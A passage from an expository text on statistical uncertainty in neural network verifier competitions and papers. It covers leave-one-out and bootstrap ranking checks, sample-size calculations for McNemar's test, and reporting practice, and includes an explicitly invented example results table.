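Counting all instances equally would reduce the noise, but it would give 40% of the weight in 2025 to a single benchmark, safeNLP. The choice of weights affects the ranking, since NNV came fifth by overall score but last by number of instances solved, with 1,101 to nnenum's 1,596. Weighting benchmarks equally is reasonable for a competition meant to reward tools that handle many kinds of problem, but the resulting scores need wider margins of error than the total of 2,699 instances would suggest.

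### Leaving out one benchmark

A quick way to check a ranking is to remove each benchmark in turn and add up the scores again. Each benchmark contributes at most 100 points to the gap between two tools, so only gaps of less than 100 can reverse. Under the zero-tolerance scoring of 2025, the gaps between neighbouring tools were 137, 202, 241, 191, 56 and 147 points. Only the fifth, between NNV (796.4 points) and nnenum (740.3), is small enough to reverse.

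The order of NNV and nnenum reverses if either of two benchmarks that nnenum skipped is removed. Without CIFAR-100, where NNV scored 100, nnenum leads by 740.3 to 696.4. If the benchmark on distribution shift is removed instead, nnenum leads by 740.3 to 721.4. NNV's fifth place therefore depends heavily on the number of benchmarks it entered.

First place is much more secure. α,β-CROWN scored higher than NeuralSAT on eight benchmarks and tied it on the other eight, so no selection from the 16 can put NeuralSAT ahead. Removing CIFAR-100 shrinks the lead the most, from 136.7 points to 96.2.

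The size of α,β-CROWN's lead is less certain than the fact that it leads. Participants propose many of the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose four of the 16: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, NN4Sys and SoundnessBench. Without those four, the lead over NeuralSAT is 21.0 points, and 16.7 of those points come from two cersyve instances that NeuralSAT did not solve.

### Resampling a whole competition

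Leaving out one benchmark shows whether a ranking depends on it, but gives no probabilities. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, use the bootstrap to estimate how often a ranking would change with a different sample of instances. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw instances at random from the competition's list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the old one. Some instances appear several times and others not at all.
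2. Look up every tool's existing results on the drawn instances, and compute scores and ranks by the official rules.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of each tool's scores as its confidence interval. The same can be done for its ranks.

The method needs no new runs, and since all tools share each resampled list, it preserves the pairing between them.

Fawcett and colleagues also use the resampled scores to group tools that are statistically indistinguishable. They compare the tool that comes first most often with each of the others. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the other tool does at least as well. After Holm's correction, every tool that is not significantly worse joins the winner in the first group. They then remove that group and repeat the procedure on the rest. Holm's correction limits the error rate within each round, but not across all rounds.

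They applied this to 17 tracks of three competitions: the 2016 contest for solvers of logical formulas (SAT), the 2014 planning competition and the 2015 ImageNet image recognition contest. In the main SAT track, with 29 solvers and 500 instances, the official winner came first in only 38% of the resamples, and 17 solvers tied for first place. For 164 of the 500 instances, removing that instance alone changed the official ranking, and for 36 of them it changed the order of the top three.

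The official top three were clearly separated in five of the 17 tracks and all tied in six. Only one track, with just four competitors, kept its complete official order. In six tracks, at least one tool was placed in a better group than a tool officially ranked above it. This can happen because the test compares each tool with the winner. If a tool's results closely follow the winner's, the difference between them is estimated more precisely, so a smaller gap can be significant.

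The 17 tools that tie for first in Fawcett and colleagues' ranking are tools that the data cannot separate, though more instances might. The researchers do not suggest naming all 17 as winners. One SAT track with 5,000 instances had a single clear winner, although its solvers may also have differed more in performance.

To rank first, a tool must beat all the others, which is harder than beating the runner-up alone. *What Comes Next?* (2026) ranked 32 configurations of story-generating AI systems. The leader beat the runner-up in 89.1% of resamples but came first overall in 88.1%, because a third configuration sometimes overtook both. The difference can be much larger when many tools have similar scores.

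Because the competition penalizes wrong answers, a single one can move a resampled score between 100 and zero. CORA's wrong answer on cersyve is missing from 35% of resampled lists of 12 instances, where CORA scores 100, and present in the other 65%, where it scores zero. The bootstrap can repeat only errors that a tool has already made, so it shows no such risk for a tool without wrong answers, even if that tool was only lucky.

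### Instances, benchmarks or both

Fawcett and colleagues resampled the planning data within each of 14 problem domains, so every resample had 20 instances from each domain. Verifier results can be resampled the same way, within each benchmark. This treats the benchmarks as fixed and their instances as random draws, so it suits predictions about new instances from the same 16 benchmarks. Where several instances share an image, the unit of resampling should be the image.

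Resampling whole benchmarks is appropriate when a ranking is used to predict results on new kinds of problem. *TraceDance* (2026), which ranks nine language models on 107 benchmarks, resamples the benchmarks 5,000 times. One model came first in 99.9% of the resamples, and the rank intervals of the next four all fell within places 2 to 5. Also resampling the instances within each benchmark widened the intervals only slightly.

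The choice can decide the outcome. Let d be NNV's score minus nnenum's on one benchmark, and B the number of benchmarks. When whole benchmarks are resampled, the standard deviation of NNV's total lead is

√(Σd² − (Σd)²/B)

which comes to 171 points for a lead of 56. By a normal approximation with a small correction for skew, NNV would finish ahead in about 62% of resamples, not much better than a coin toss.

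Resampling instances within benchmarks gives a very different answer. The standard deviation of NNV's lead would be only about 30 points even if the instances solved by NNV and nnenum overlapped as little as their totals allow, and NNV would stay ahead in about 97% of resamples or more. nnenum skipped five of the 16 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and the one on distribution shift, where NNV scored 100 and 75 points. Those two benchmarks are in every resample, so NNV always scores highly on them. The evidence for NNV's lead is therefore good for these 16 kinds of problem but poor for others. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that some of NNV's proofs are false.

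The choice hardly matters for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When whole benchmarks are resampled, NeuralSAT can at best tie α,β-CROWN, and only if all 16 draws come from the eight benchmarks on which the two tied, which has a probability of one in 65,536.

Treating the benchmarks as a random sample is a strong assumption, because tool developers propose many of them and a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it. With only sixteen benchmarks, a bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The result is better read as a test of how much the ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks than as a probability about future problems.

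If each tool runs several times, the runs can be resampled as a third layer. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of language models that write code, resamples the problems and then the runs within each problem. It could separate only 3 of 15 neighbouring pairs of models at the 95% level. The verification competition publishes one run per instance, so this step is not possible with its data.

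A paper should name the sources of variation that its resampling leaves out. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states in two sentences that its intervals exclude variation between training runs and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

### The 2026 ranking

Ladner and colleagues report scores, counts and run times for the 2026 competition, but no confidence intervals, repeated runs or significance tests. The table adds a leave-one-out check to their main-track scores. The last column shows how many of the 24 benchmarks would each, if removed on its own, put the next tool in the table ahead.

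| Place | Tool | Score | Lead over next tool | Removals that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 65.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 465.0 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 88.1 | 1 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 576.0 | 0 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 94.0 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 55.0 | 3 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 16.0 | 7 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 319.2 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 15.0 | 7 |
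| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 161.0 | 0 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 38.5 | 2 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 450.8 | 0 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | – | – |

Five of the 12 neighbouring pairs can change order. PyRAT's third place depends on the safeNLP benchmark, where NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers but scored zero because of 86 wrong ones. Without that benchmark, NeuralSAT would lead PyRAT by 1725.5 to 1716.7.

The contest for first place was closer than in 2025. α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, a new verifier, and the two tied on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of the lead, 38.9 points, came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. The instances in that benchmark were built from only nine images.

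When whole benchmarks are resampled, α,β-CROWN finishes ahead of Vibecheck in roughly 95% of resamples, based on a calculation from the benchmark scores. That is right at Fawcett and colleagues' threshold for a clear win.

A single wrong answer could also have changed the winner. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cersyve instances. One wrong answer there would have cut its score on the benchmark from 100 to zero and its total to 2244.0, 34.6 points behind Vibecheck. Its one wrong answer in the main track was on SoundnessBench, where its 59 correct answers kept its score at 83.0.

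## Planning a comparison and reporting its uncertainty

Some of the close results in the competition tables were unlikely to be conclusive because the benchmarks had too few instances to detect differences of that size. A researcher can check for this before running any experiments.

### How many instances a comparison needs

Let δ be the true difference between two verifiers' solved fractions and ψ the true share of discordant instances. The scores of +1, −1 and 0 used earlier for the paired interval have variance ψ − δ². If δ = 0, the average score over n instances has a standard deviation of √(ψ/n). In the large-sample form of McNemar's test, the observed gap is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 times this standard deviation.

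The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach it, the true gap must exceed the threshold by z_β = 0.84 standard deviations:

δ = z_(α/2) · √(ψ/n) + z_β · √((ψ − δ²)/n)

Here z_(α/2) is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. Solving for n gives

n = (z_(α/2)√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

For a gap of two points with 6% discordant instances, the two terms in the numerator are 0.480 and 0.205, so n is 0.6856²/0.0004, or about 1,175.

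| True difference | ψ = 6% | ψ = 10% | ψ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,710 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,175 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 186 | 312 | 626 |
| 10 points | impossible | 76 | 155 |

The exact test needs roughly 2/δ more instances, which is 100 more for a two-point gap and 40 more for a five-point gap. If several instances share an image, the researcher should also multiply the sample size by the design effect.

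Testing the tools on separate samples would take far more work, because detecting a two-point gap near 60% would require about 9,400 instances for each tool. The paired formula gives the same number when ψ is 48%, the disagreement rate for two tools that each solve 60% of instances independently of each other. Pairing therefore saves work only to the extent that the tools tend to solve the same instances.

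The hardest part is guessing ψ. Earlier results can help, even when they omit the discordant counts. König reports each verifier's marginal contribution, which is the number of instances that only that verifier solved. On the 2,500 instances with handwritten digits and ReLU networks, three GPU-based verifiers together solved 2,308, including 8 that only BaDNB solved. The other two, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, therefore solved 2,300 together. Since α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and MN-BaB 2,103, the discordant counts are 197 and 53, and ψ is 10%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives counts of 475 and 286, and a ψ of 30%. For an old and a new version of one verifier, ψ may be only slightly larger than δ. If the new version solves everything the old one did plus another 2%, the formula gives 390 instances.

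With ψ at 10%, a test on 200 instances has only about a 14% chance of detecting a true two-point gap. A significant result would also exaggerate the gap. With 20 discordant instances, the exact test requires a split of at least 15 to 5, so the observed gap would have to be at least five points, two and a half times the true one.

Showing that two tools are practically equal takes even more instances. If they are truly equal and ψ is 10%, an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies within two percentage points of zero requires about 2,600 instances.

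### Why the lists stay short

With a time limit of 100 seconds per instance, a tool could take about 56 hours to run 2,000 instances. The competition caps the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues give the examples of six instances with one-hour limits or 100 instances with 3.6-minute limits. At 100 seconds each, the cap allows 216 instances. If ψ is 10%, 216 instances give 80% power only for gaps of about six percentage points or more.

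Tools usually need less time than the cap allows because they solve many instances early, but timeouts set a minimum on the total running time. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances unsolved. At that rate, it would leave 710 of 2,000 instances unsolved, and these would take about 20 hours if they all ran to the time limit. An instance that neither tool solves takes both of them the full time limit and contributes nothing to McNemar's test, but nobody can tell in advance which instances these are.

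Outside the competition, authors set their own time limits, and the total computing time can be much higher. König's study of 79 networks, with 100 images for each, used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) allowed five hours for each of 189 instances, or up to 945 hours for one method. Manino and colleagues allowed 900 seconds for each of their 912 programs, or up to 228 hours for each tool.

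Teams can still use large samples if they accept long computing times. In a run of α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the timeouts on the narrower network alone took about 183 hours.

A shorter time limit makes it possible to run more instances with the same compute, but it changes what the comparison measures. If a verifier solves 22 instances per unit of log time near the limit, as in the earlier example, halving the limit removes about 15 of its 200 solved instances. A tool that starts slowly and catches up later would lose more than its rival.

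### More instances or more runs

Suppose a team can afford a fixed number N of runs for each tool. It can run N instances once each, or fewer instances several times. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two tools' probabilities of solving instance i, and let w be the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs, added up over both tools. With R runs on each of n random instances,

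Var(estimated difference) = [Var(dᵢ) + w/R] / n = [R · Var(dᵢ) + w] / N

For a claim about new instances, this is smallest when R = 1, so the whole budget should go to new instances. Suppose the gap is two points and ψ = 10%, of which 2.5 points come from run-to-run variation, for example because each tool solves 5% of instances half the time. With one run per instance, the comparison needs 1,960 instances. Five runs per instance reduce this to about 1,570 instances, but each tool then needs about 7,800 runs instead of 1,960.

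For a claim about a fixed list, n cannot change and Var(dᵢ) is irrelevant. The remaining variance is w/(nR), which only repeated runs can reduce. On a list of 200 with the same w, the gap between the tools has a standard deviation of 1.1 points with one run and 0.5 with five.

A single repeat of the list is enough for a rough estimate of this noise. If two runs of a tool disagree on D instances, the standard deviation of its solved fraction from run to run is about

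√(D/2) / n

Five disagreements on 200 instances give an estimate of 1.6 instances, or 0.8 percentage points. The estimate is crude when there are few disagreements, but it is enough to tell whether a lead of two or three instances could easily disappear in another run.

When comparing training methods, variation between training seeds can limit precision more than the number of images verified. Suppose the true certified fractions are near 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, and the compute budget allows 3,000 verifications per method. Verifying one network on 3,000 images estimates the method's average with a standard error of 3.1 points. Using three networks with 1,000 different images each reduces this to 1.9 points, and using ten with 300 each reduces it to 1.3. Training the extra networks also takes compute, which for large networks may exceed the compute used for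 verification.

### What authors report

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist with a question on whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under its guidelines, authors can report confidence intervals or significance tests, and should state which source of variation the error bars capture.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) present BICCOS, a part of α,β-CROWN that turns each solved subproblem into a constraint on the rest of the search, in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. They answered "NA" to the checklist question about error bars, on the grounds that "Verification results are deterministic on the benchmarks" and therefore need none. The checklist defines "NA" to mean that a paper has no experiments, but this paper has many.

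The justification could hold only for a fixed list of instances, not for a claim about new ones. Even on a fixed list, α,β-CROWN's results can vary, as they did in the five-seed test on SoundnessBench.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, answered "No" to the same question and explained, "There are no error bars to be reported for our main experiments." Their method handles perturbations measured in the L2 norm, and on five networks it raises verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 points, or by 27 to 63.5 points with branch and bound.

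The omission matters little for these gains. Percentages in half-point steps imply at least 200 images per network, and a 17-point gap on 200 images is a difference of 34 images. Even if the two methods disagreed on every image, the split would be 117 to 83, with p = 0.02. An interval would still show how large the improvement is likely to be on other images.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports much smaller gains from speeding up α,β-CROWN by cutting away parts of a region the search no longer needs to consider. On one CIFAR-10 network, the paper describes its 51.5% as surpassing the 51.0% of BICCOS alone. The list has 200 images, so the difference is one image (103 against 102), and the exact p-value is 1.

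The full set of results is more convincing. Adding the new method to BICCOS increased the number of proofs on seven of 11 benchmarks and never reduced it. The gains were 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 10 instances. Only the gains of six and 10 are large enough to be significant individually, and the gain of six is significant only if BICCOS alone proved nothing that the new combination missed. Seven changes in the same direction would have p = 0.016 if the method had no effect, although several of the networks may share test images. The method also reduced the average number of subproblems on that CIFAR-10 network from 5,758 to 2,678. Search effort can show an improvement even when the number of proofs hardly changes, but each average here covers only the instances that the method in question proved, so the two averages are not over identical sets of instances.

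*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has a similar pattern. The paper proposes a search that skips some subproblems, and tests it on five networks with 100 problems each and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Its better variant certified 0, 0, 2, 5 and 2 more instances than α,β-CROWN. None of these gaps reaches the six-instance minimum, but the difference in total, 373 against 364, could be significant if α,β-CROWN certified few instances that the new tool did not. The results table gives only totals, so readers cannot check this. The paper also reports average time savings of 17% to 29%, along with best and worst cases, which show variation between problems rather than between repeated runs.

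Readers can easily mistake variation across instances for variation across repeated runs. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on 225 instances constructed to be robust. They report run times as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation, and their caption correctly states that the variability is across instances. On one family of 14 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 13 and averaged 69.5 seconds. If the remaining instance ran to the 600-second limit, the standard deviation must be at least about 150 seconds, even if repeated runs on each instance would take exactly the same time. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that they could use only "a limited number of repeated seeds" because of the computation required.

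*Clip-and-Verify* also reports standard deviations for the error of its bounds. They come from 30 million solver calls during the search on a single instance, so they describe the solver's accuracy, not how the certified fraction would vary.

Some of these papers give more detail about why instances have no answer. Troxell and colleagues separate timeouts from errors and unsupported networks. nnenum failed to solve 123 of their 225 instances, but 77 of those were errors or unsupported networks, which more time would not have fixed. Manino and colleagues separate timeouts from "unknown" results. In their data, the tool 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 of 912 programs and timed out on only four. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* counts timeouts and memory failures separately.

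Counts for each group of instances can also show disagreements between verifiers that don't appear in the totals. In the study by Troxell and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 193 instances and NeuralSAT solved 188. α,β-CROWN solved 7, 5 and 1 more instances than NeuralSAT on three families, while NeuralSAT solved 8 more on another. α,β-CROWN therefore solved at least 13 instances that NeuralSAT did not, and NeuralSAT solved at least 8 that α,β-CROWN did not, which gives a p-value of at least 0.38. From the totals alone, the split could have been 5 to 0.

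### A model results table

Suppose a team expects a five-point gap between two verifiers and about 10% discordant instances. The formula gives 312 instances, and the allowance for the exact test raises this to about 350. The team draws 350 correctly classified test images at random and runs both verifiers on them twice. All the figures below are invented.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
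| Verified | 214 | 196 |
| Falsified | 31 | 30 |
| Timed out | 103 | 119 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 | 5 |
| Certified fraction (95% Wilson interval) | 61.1% (55.9–66.1%) | 56.0% (50.8–61.1%) |
| Solved fraction (95% Wilson interval) | 70.0% (65.0–74.6%) | 64.6% (59.4–69.4%) |
| Instances that only this tool solved | 28 | 9 |
| Solved in a second run with new seeds | 243 | 227 |
| Instances with a different outcome in the second run | 6 | 5 |

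The text could then read:

> On 350 CIFAR-10 test images, drawn with random seed 7 from those the network classifies correctly, verifier A solved 245 instances and verifier B solved 226. The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 8.8). A alone solved 28 instances and B alone solved 9 (exact McNemar p = 0.003). In a second run with new verifier seeds, A solved 243 and B solved 227. Both verifiers ran on one A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory and a time limit of 100 seconds, excluding startup. The file results.csv lists the outcome, run time and seed for every instance and run.

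The gap between the tools has a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.3 instances, estimated from the numbers of changed outcomes, so a lead of 19 on this list is very unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. The interval of 2.0 to 8.8 points applies to new images on the same network, and the experiment does not support claims about other networks.

Most of this information takes almost no effort to report. The counts already exist, and readers can calculate the intervals from them, so an author short of space could omit the intervals. The discordant split takes two numbers, and readers usually can't recover it from the totals.

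A file of individual outcomes is even more useful, because readers can group instances by image, resample the list or pair the results with those of a later tool. Such a pairing is fair only if the hardware and time limit match. The competition publishes individual outcomes, and Troxell and colleagues released theirs.

Authors should give the hardware and software versions for each tool, which takes only a line or two. In the 2025 competition, PyRAT, nnenum and SobolBox ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while the other four tools ran on one with a GPU. The organisers also measured each tool's startup time and adjusted the time limits for it. Counting startup time against a limit of 100 seconds will give different results from excluding it. Verifier seeds also take little space to report, and they help others reproduce a run.

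The second run is the first step that takes a lot of time. In this example, it adds up to 19 hours for the two tools together. It is worth doing when a claim about a fixed list depends on a difference of a few instances, as with 103 proofs against 102, but not when the gap is dozens of instances. If the claim is about new images, the same 19 hours would be better spent on another 350 images.

Retraining networks with several seeds usually takes more compute than any other part of a comparison. It is necessary for a paper that proposes a training method, but not for a paper about a verifier, where the networks are given.
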